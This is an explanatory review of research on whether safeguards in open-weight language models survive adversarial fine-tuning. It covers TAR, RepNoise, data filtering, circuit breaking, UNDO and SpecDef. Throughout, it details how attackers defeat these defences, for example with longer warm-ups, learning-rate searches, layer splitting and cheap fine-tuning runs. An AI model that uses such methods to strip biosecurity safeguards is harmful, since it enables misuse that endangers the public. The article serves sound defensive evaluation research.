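Retraining had removed the weakness to chat templates, but it had also made the model worse at discussing harmless biology, which a safeguard against bioweapons should leave intact. The team wrote 100 harmless questions with GPT-4o's help, such as "What is microbiology?", and v2 often replied with gibberish. They then used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to compute the perplexity of the answers, which measures how hard each token is to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity of 16 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard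 as choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, v1's had 5.0 and v2's had 16.4.

TAR made the model more willing to help with other kinds of harm. v2 complied fully with 18.8% of the 330 prohibited instructions in HEx-PHI, the set from the 2023 fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. That was more than four times the undefended model's rate. Qi, Wei and colleagues think TAR's training may have overwritten some of the model's refusal training. A developer who released this model to reduce the risk of bioweapons would have made it easier to misuse for fraud or harassment, even without fine-tuning.

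RepNoise seems to do much less damage. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a model treated with it scored 45% on MMLU, compared with 46% for the original model, and learned new harmless writing tasks just as well. RepNoise's main problem is that it doesn't reliably stop the attacks.

### How much of the original claims survives

The defenders can reasonably answer several of the criticisms. Tamirisa and colleagues removed the contaminated data that had caused v1's weakness to chat templates, and v2 scored between 24% and 28% on the biosecurity questions in all four prompt formats that Qi, Wei and colleagues tried. The final TAR paper also claims resistance to only 500 steps of fine-tuning, while the attacks in the re-test ran for 1,000. Strictly speaking, the re-test refutes the early claim of "thousands" but does not settle the later one.

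But the later claim also has gaps. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that LoRA attacks got past the safeguard within 500 steps. Their final paper discusses the re-test, but none of its 26 attacks has a warm-up longer than 30 steps. Neither team reports what a 100-step warm-up achieves in 500 steps, which would be the obvious next experiment.

Rosati and colleagues wrote that an attacker could defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates, more data or a thorough search for good settings, and that it didn't protect against harmful data that differed from the data used to train it. But they hadn't expected it to fail at the learning rates they had tested, on the same data in a different order.

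Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that safeguards like these may still make attacks harder for some people. An amateur who tries one attack with unsuitable settings might give up. Anyone who has read about the problem needs only a few more runs or a different schedule, neither of which is expensive, and amateurs can then download the resulting model. Such safeguards might be more useful for preventing accidents, where nobody is trying to get around them. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest this as a worthwhile goal, though it is a bad sign that RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

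An accurate rating for TAR, modeled on the 15-minute rating for safes, might cover full fine-tuning for up to 500 steps with a warm-up of 30 steps or fewer, and exclude LoRA. But it would give a developer very little information about the risk of releasing the model, because an attacker can lengthen a warm-up by changing one number, whereas a burglar who needs more than 15 minutes runs a greater risk of getting caught. A useful rating would have to set a limit that attackers would find hard to exceed, such as one on computing power, data or expertise, and testers would have to try every seed, schedule and fine-tuning method they could within that limit.

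## Does leaving dangerous material out of training make a safeguard last?

TAR and RepNoise start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and the re-tests suggest that neither method removed it. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published a test of leaving such material out of training. They removed documents related to biological threats from a training set, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and fine-tuned those models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps.

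They also trained an unfiltered model in the same way, so that any difference would come from the filtering. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion (the "annealing" phase) included many more scientific papers and worked instructions. The training data for the filtered models included some documents twice to reach the same total.

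### A word list and a classifier

The training set held more than 400 million documents, and running a large language model on all of them would have taken too much computing, so the filter has two stages. In the first, software searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, extracted from papers on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web text, stay in the training set. In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT checks the remaining documents and removes those that resemble the dual-use papers. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

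O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The "strong filter" skips the second stage and removes every document with two listed terms. This removes 8% or 9% of documents in each phase. The "weak filter" treats the web text the same way but uses both stages for the annealing data, where it removes 5%.

Both versions of the filter remove a lot of harmless text. On one labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. Even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short and a news story about oil prices during the pandemic.

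### Questions that a model can answer without the facts

WMDP's biosecurity questions are a poor measure of what a model knows. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the answer options.

They therefore made two stricter tests. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, never shows the options together. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

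| Model before any attack | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they still score 9 or 10 points above guessing, but this may not reflect much real knowledge. The best of the three models that saw only the answer options got 54.67% of the full set right. Without the 405 dropped questions, it got about 34% of the remaining 868 right, which is close to the filtered models' score.

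The filtered models might also have done badly because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the weak-filter model and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The unfiltered model is weak for its size because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the stricter multiple-choice test. The experiment therefore tests whether an attack can close a gap of about 10 points between the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering might have removed much more knowledge from a more capable model.

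### What prompts alone would have shown

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and added circuit breaking, the method that appears as representation rerouting in the earlier comparisons of safeguards. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA add-ons, here in six of the model's layers, with two goals. On harmless text, the model's activations should stay as they were. On hazardous text, they should become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones:

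h(x; w) · h(x; w₀) = 0,

where h stands for the activations on a passage x, w₀ for the original weights and w for the weights with the add-ons. The later layers learned to work with the original activations, so the new ones scramble the model's processing of the passage. A second version combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training (LAT). O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it is expensive and damages the model.

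Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 sample questions with correct answers, while filtering generally held up better against the attack strings that GCG finds. A developer with only these results would probably choose circuit breaking because it is much cheaper.

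### 10,000 steps on the exam's source material

The attack used the collection of papers from which Li and colleagues had drawn the WMDP questions. Each run made two passes through it, totaling about 305 million tokens, with 16 passages per step and a learning rate of 0.00002. Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, 20 times as many as most of the attacks in the final TAR study.

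All the models' scores rose, according to a summary by O'Brien and colleagues on EleutherAI's blog. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training. The filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one at the end. The study graphs the attack results but does not list the final scores.

O'Brien and colleagues count a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scores lower than the unfiltered model after the attack. They acknowledge that this is a modest standard, and they prefer "tamper-resistance" to "tamper-robustness" because they expect that an attacker with enough good data could overcome any filter. They hope filtering will be sufficient against attackers who have little.

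The choice of data probably made the attack a demanding test of the safeguard. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most relevant. This raised WMDP scores less than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the original papers did. An attacker with all the filtered-out documents would probably do better.

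The attack settings are a weaker point. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks, but their graphs show the average of four runs, not the best one. They mention a warm-up only for a side experiment, where it made the attacks slightly more successful. The learning rate could also matter. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that some slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the attacker tried a wide enough range of rates. The filtered models may not fail in the same way, since they have less to recover, but a similar search of learning rates would be a useful check.

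In the side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data of a filtered model. They hoped that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn, but the false papers often raised the model's WMDP score. Since false papers can't teach correct biology, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the vocabulary helped the model guess. Part of the rise during the main attack may have the same cause, in which case the filtered models learned even less than their scores suggest.

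### Harmless text as a test of a defence

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning on unrelated text would bring the knowledge back, as it had with TAR. They repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the other settings the same. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The models with circuit breaking must therefore still have had the knowledge in their weights. The filtered models' results stayed flat, as expected if they had never learned it, but this evidence is less conclusive because fine-tuning on harmless text closer to biology, like the text that revived TAR's knowledge, might have changed their results.

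The test also matters in practice, because an attacker who can remove a safeguard by fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles needs no dangerous data or expertise in biology.

### Does the result hold in other models?

Casper (2025), one of the study's two lead authors, said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the work improved on earlier methods roughly tenfold, and called it a proof of concept. By then, some developers of larger models had also reported filtering their training data, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had described how they filtered, how much they removed or what difference it made.

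Two later studies examined this question by training new models. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with filtering only the tokens labelled as medical. They either hid these tokens from the model or left them out of the loss. Token-level filtering preserves the harmless parts of a document that mentions medicine only in passing.

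Filtering worked better as the models grew. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford also found filtering ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, which agrees with the earlier estimate.

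In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a much less encouraging figure for filtering alone. They removed the most medical fifth of a web-text collection and trained models with up to one billion weights on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted the training tokens it needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level fastest.

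| Safeguard in the largest model | PubMed tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 100,000 tokens would take about three steps. Their filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens.

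The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tests for when filtering had failed. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical text, which a model can lower quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, well before it knows enough facts to answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on particular facts. The studies also differ in model size and subject, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the measure. But a claim that filtering resists a certain amount of fine-tuning means little unless it specifies the test for failure.

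The last row of the table describes Glarou and Jaggi's own method. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. This tripled the number of tokens needed to undo the safeguard in the smallest model, which has 113 million weights, and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. The method made general text only slightly harder to predict than it is for an unfiltered model, and it lowered performance on biology questions a little more than filtering alone did. The method is new, and its developers ran these attacks themselves.

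Neither study repeats the 10,000-step attack on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Both also used smaller models, so their evidence that filtering becomes more effective with model size covers only sizes well below those of the largest open-weight models.

Similar work has begun on specialised biology models, which process proteins or genes instead of language. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some already leave dual-use data out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warned that such a model's activations might still contain knowledge useful for misuse, and proposed testing it with probes as well as malicious fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 35 million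 to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was again larger in bigger models.

### Copying a model that has unlearned

Filtering requires a developer to sort an entire training set and train a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get similar resistance from a model that already exists. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of another (the teacher). The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

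KL = Σ p_teacher(i) × log[p_teacher(i) / p_student(i)], summed over every token i,

which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Their first experiment shows why a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it could relearn. They trained a small model on English and Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted knowledge, and a second model on English alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's predictions almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

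Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates, and kept the attacker's best result at each point in training. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. The other student learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. It would have been hard to distinguish the students by prompting them, because their outputs were nearly the same.

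Developers would not normally have a teacher model with none of the dangerous knowledge, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. These models relearned the material quickly when attacked directly. Student models trained from random weights to imitate them were much more resistant, in some cases almost as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The students learned by copying the teachers' outputs, which revealed little of the dangerous knowledge after unlearning.

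Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The weights of the damaged model are

w_damaged = (1 − α) × w_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α made the model more resistant but required more training to repair it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect filtering in these small experiments with 60% to 80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

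The results on a realistic task were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and attacked it in seven ways with WMDP-related data. UNDO resisted relearning better than unlearning alone, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to insufficient repair, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training set. A developer with more computing power could test that explanation. Until someone does, the strongest evidence for UNDO comes from tests on languages and arithmetic in models with 100 million to 300 million weights.

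### When the attacker supplies the missing text

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

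Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. The combination also resisted prompts with sample questions better than filtering alone. But none of the models, with or without circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Casper and colleagues still list this kind of attack as one that has no tamper-resistant defence.

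How serious the weakness is depends on how much the model helps an attacker. An attacker who has already found the right paper could read it, and O'Brien and colleagues think a model would offer limited extra help. Their experiment also gives the model exactly the right abstract each time, so the model doesn't have to search for it, which is the hard part for a novice. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field. If the same is true of language models, a filtered model would be worse at finding the dangerous paper, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

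### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering did much less to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion weights that Maini and colleagues had built, one trained on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps, making five passes through 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, 16 examples per step. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests. On average, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the ordinary ones, and they were considerably easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples.

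O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. They use "knowledge" to mean precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads. If a filter removes nearly all of those documents, the model can't work out the facts from the rest. A propensity is a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. It doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can acquire it from a few examples. Harassment and simple fraud require almost no specialist knowledge, so on this account filtering would do little to prevent them.

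Maini and colleagues, and another group that studied toxic text, suggested that a model needs to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may be true of how a model tends to behave but doubt that it applies to scientific knowledge. This distinction fits the results so far, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and the evidence on refusals comes from variants of only two small models.

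Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering to remove medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions more successfully than an unfiltered model did, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising such questions. This is some evidence that a developer could filter out dangerous facts and still train the model to refuse questions about them.

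## What does a count of steps measure, and how many are enough?

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues list the largest fine-tuning attacks in eleven studies, including their own, that tried to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. The longest runs range from 8 to 10,000 steps. The table shows five of these studies, including one from 2024 in which Łucki and colleagues attacked models that had undergone unlearning. The last column gives the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

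| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

These are budgets, not the numbers of steps the attacks needed. The table takes each study's maximum separately, so the last column is an upper limit. For instance, most of the attacks on TAR processed only half as many examples as the table shows.

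Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but used one example per step. An attacker using a batch size of 128 would process the same number of examples in 24 steps.

### Tokens, computation and money

Examples also differ in length, so tokens are a better unit. In the 10,000-step attack, each example had up to 2,048 tokens, which gives a maximum of

10,000 × 16 × 2,048 = 327,680,000 tokens.

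The attack actually used about 305 million tokens. The model had originally trained on 550 billion, so the attack added less than 0.06%. Each original training step covered about 4.2 million tokens, the same number as 128 full steps of the attack. The whole attack therefore used at most as many tokens as 78 of the model's 131,130 original training steps.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The attack that trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The 1,000-step attack with which Qi, Wei and colleagues broke TAR took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷. The longer attack used 10 times as many steps, 2.5 times as many examples and about 14 times as much computation.

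The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Training the model had taken about 15,600 chip-hours on the slightly older H100. If an H200 rents for $3 to $6 an hour, one attack costs about $100 to $200. Casper and colleagues suggest that an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their estimate fits attacks with small batches and short examples better than this one. Either way, few people who want to misuse a model would find the cost of computing a serious obstacle.

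Data may be harder to get. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hold an attacker back, and it probably depends on the safeguard. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a software package that strips safeguards from models for testing, comes with a training set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. A few people could write that many in a day. But an attacker who wants to teach biology to a model trained on filtered data needs thousands of relevant papers.

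### The same safeguard at 126 steps and at 10,000

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports how many steps an attack needed, which is more useful than the maximum it was allowed. The researchers trained each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biosecurity questions, six per step, and tested it on 255 others. They stopped training when accuracy passed 60% or after 510 steps. The last three columns give the average number of steps at three learning rates.

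| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no safeguard | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama with RMU | 26% | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| Llama with TAR | 29% | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Strong-filter model | 41% | Not given | Not reached | 126 |

Someone who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate could report that it withstands 510 steps of fine-tuning, but it lasted only 66 steps at the two higher rates. These runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first 51 steps, a longer warm-up than in any of the TAR developers' attacks. The result is further evidence against the claim that TAR resists 500 steps, although this attack trained on exam questions, whereas the developers' attacks mostly used biology text.

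At the highest rate, the attack took about seven times as many steps against TAR as against the model without a safeguard, and only twice as many against ELM. This ratio is a better measure of a safeguard than the step count alone, because a weak attack takes many steps against any model.

The filtered model passed 60% in 126 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. Both results can be right. The shorter attack used a somewhat higher learning rate and trained on questions instead of papers. It also counted as a success once the model reached a fixed score on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Some models can score above 50% on those questions from the answer options alone, so learning to spot clues in the options could take a model most of the way to 60%. With 255 test questions, the standard error is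 about 3 points. The 126 steps may therefore have taught the model very little biology.

### Was the knowledge hidden or gone?

An attack can raise a model's score by uncovering knowledge that the safeguard had hidden, or by teaching the model something new. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that counting steps can't distinguish the two, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed. A safeguard that only slows down fine-tuning would also look as if it had removed knowledge.

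They define removal in terms of information. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer and U(w) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(w); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In other words, someone who examined the weights would have no better chance of giving the right year than someone who tossed a coin.

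Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed an attack to estimate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. This fine-tuning doesn't supply the test facts, so if the model starts answering questions about them correctly, the information must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

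They used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, mainly with a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Besides historical dates, they used school and university subjects with little overlap and a version of WMDP without questions that relied on the same facts. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, a method that raises the loss on the unwanted facts, and one that trains the model on wrong answers. Their measure is

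recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 62% after the attack, or 81% of the original's margin over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU had damaged the model so badly that it was guessing on other subjects, the attack recovered many of the historical dates.

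The method depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had not been trained on these people, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the birth years, and tested it on the rest. Its best score across all settings was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers used the same birth years to make a model in which they knew the information was hidden. They taught it the years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, but the information must still have been there because the suppression training had not changed the first half. The attack raised accuracy back to 83%.

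Facts that a model learned through fine-tuning seem easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birth years in the ordinary way and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, about what guessing would produce. Researchers who test unlearning on newly added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on a model's original knowledge.

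A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the information was gone, because a safeguard might hide each fact separately, and uncovering some would then not uncover the others. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which researchers can't split into independent pieces.

For skills, and for large subjects such as virology, a better comparison is a model trained without the material. If an unlearned model recovers the material much faster than the comparison model learns it under the same attack, the unlearned model probably retained some of it. The filtered models provide this comparison for biology. Few testers can make this comparison, because it requires training a second model from scratch.

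### Claimed and confirmed resistance

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. The best resistance they know of that second-party tests have confirmed is around several hundred steps. They say ordinary safety training and unlearning consistently fail within dozens of steps.

The gap between these figures may be smaller than it looks, because one is in examples and the other in steps. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples, so a second-party test of that length could confirm a claim of "tens of thousands". At four examples per step, they cover only 1,200. The comparison is clearer for TAR, because the original claim and the re-tests are both in steps.

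### Can a defender make each step achieve less?

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also develops a theory of safeguards that slow an attacker's training. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, is its lead author.

The theory is about curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Take a single weight w with a loss of ½Lw², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lw, so one step with learning rate η gives

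new w = (1 − ηL) × w.

If η is larger than 2/L, w overshoots zero by more at every step and the training diverges. In a model with many weights, the direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose the highest curvature is 100, and the attacker needs to make progress in a direction where the curvature is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the remaining distance shrinks by 1% per step, so covering 90% of it takes about 229 steps. If a defender raises the highest curvature to 10,000, the attacker needs a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 23,000 steps.

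The researchers' method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input, and adds a layer that shrinks the result back. This is like replacing y = 2x with y = 0.001 × 2,000 × x. The result is the same, but adding 0.0001 to the 0.001 changes y by 10%, whereas adding it to the original 2 would have changed y by 0.005%.

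With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, attacks on an unlearned Llama model diverged within about a dozen steps at all five learning rates. The model's scores on general benchmarks barely changed, even with much larger multipliers. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and it can help the attacker if the multiplier is too low. On a model with 20 billion weights, a multiplier of 1,000 let an attacker using the lowest learning rate reach the target in about 16 steps instead of 580.

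An attacker who knows about SpecDef can combine the altered layers again. The researchers also prove a more general limit, under standard assumptions about the network. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can split each layer into k layers and reduce it to

M^(1/k).

If M is 1,000,000 and k is 3, the new value is 100. The attack makes the model larger and each training step slower, but both effects grow far more slowly than the defender's multiplier. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 10 million made the protected model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. So even a safeguard that provably requires millions of steps may protect a model only in its original form. A filtered model presents a different kind of obstacle, because changing the curvature does not supply the missing knowledge.

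### Do larger models need more steps?

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models take more steps to attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* includes experiments on unprotected models of three sizes. An attack took 10 steps to remove refusals from the model with 360 million weights. The Llama model with eight billion weights took 10 to 93 steps to reach the target on biology questions, and the model with 20 billion took 193 to 580 to reach its target. The larger models generally took more steps, but size may not be the reason, because the attacks on the largest model used LoRA and much higher learning rates, and the smallest model was evaluated on a different test.

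*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives a hint in the other direction. The study pruned models to make them less harmful, then fine-tuned them for one pass through the harmless Dolly data set. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 88% in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 59% in a Qwen model with 14 billion and 32% in one with 32 billion, compared with unpruned models given the same training. However, the Llama model belongs to a different family, and the scores of the two pruned Qwen models, 0.083 and 0.153, have wide margins of error. The study also measured how much protection remained after fine-tuning, not how many steps it took to remove it.

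The cost of a step is easier to predict, because the computation for each token grows in proportion to the number of weights. By the same rule of thumb, the 10,000-step attack on a model with 690 billion weights would need 100 times as much computation and cost about $10,000 to $20,000. That price would deter some individuals, but not a well-funded group, and LoRA could make the attack cheaper.

### When can a tester stop?

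A defender can simulate longer attacks when building a safeguard. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that does this cheaply by reusing each simulated attack for up to 1,000 steps of defensive training. The accompanying theory concerns σ, the relative error in the defender's estimate of which changes to the weights will help. For small learning rates, σ is at most about

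η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)].

T_train is the number of steps in the simulated attack, and T_test is the number in the real one. M₋ and M₊ are limits on the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G is a constant. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack, even if the defender simulates just as many steps.

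Lengthening PATCHER's simulated attacks from 50 steps to 300 made a small Qwen model much more resistant, but lengthening them further helped less. After a 2,000-step attack, the model complied with 18% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model given ordinary safety training. The attack used only 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, so it went through each one eight times. PATCHER protected the model less well when the attacker had more examples.

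The defender also has to choose T_train before release, while the attacker chooses T_test afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four chat models, trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

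Most of the defended models became more harmful than at release within the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended ones, so the defences often delayed the increase only slightly. However, any increase counts by this measure, and the smallest was only 0.022. In some runs, the model also lost much of its general ability.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length no longer increases success, a test that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for attacks on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For fine-tuning, no fixed number of steps is therefore enough. A tester should continue until the curve levels off, or until the attack has used more money and data than the expected attackers could obtain.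 The tester should also repeat this at several learning rates, because a rate that is too low can also produce a flat curve.

If harmfulness stays low throughout a test, that shows only that the defence held for the number of steps tested. In the 72 runs, one defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but even before the attack the defended model was much less capable in general than the original. Each run used a single seed, and Zloczower and colleagues say they don't know whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

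## How do current models and defences compare under the same attacks?

Zloczower and colleagues ran their attacks for 3,375 steps but tried only three learning rates. A longer run shows what happens when an attacker keeps the same settings, but some attacks fail for reasons that more steps don't fix. For example, if the first few steps break the model, later steps mostly train a model that is already broken. Qi, Wei and colleagues defeated TAR by lengthening the warm-up, without adding any steps to the original attack.

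Attackers can change such settings too, so a fair comparison must use the settings that work best against each model. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to find these settings automatically, and tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. TamperTest, by contrast, runs the same four attacks on every model.

### How the search works

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. For each of these attacks and each model, a program called Optuna tries 40 attack configurations. It chooses a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, a length between 16 and 1,024 steps, one of two schedules, one of three prompt formats and, for LoRA, the width of the added matrices. After each trial, it uses the scores so far to guess which settings to try next, a method called Bayesian optimisation. For 21 models, this makes

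21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 training runs.

The ninth attack adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged. One run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so it uses a single fixed configuration.

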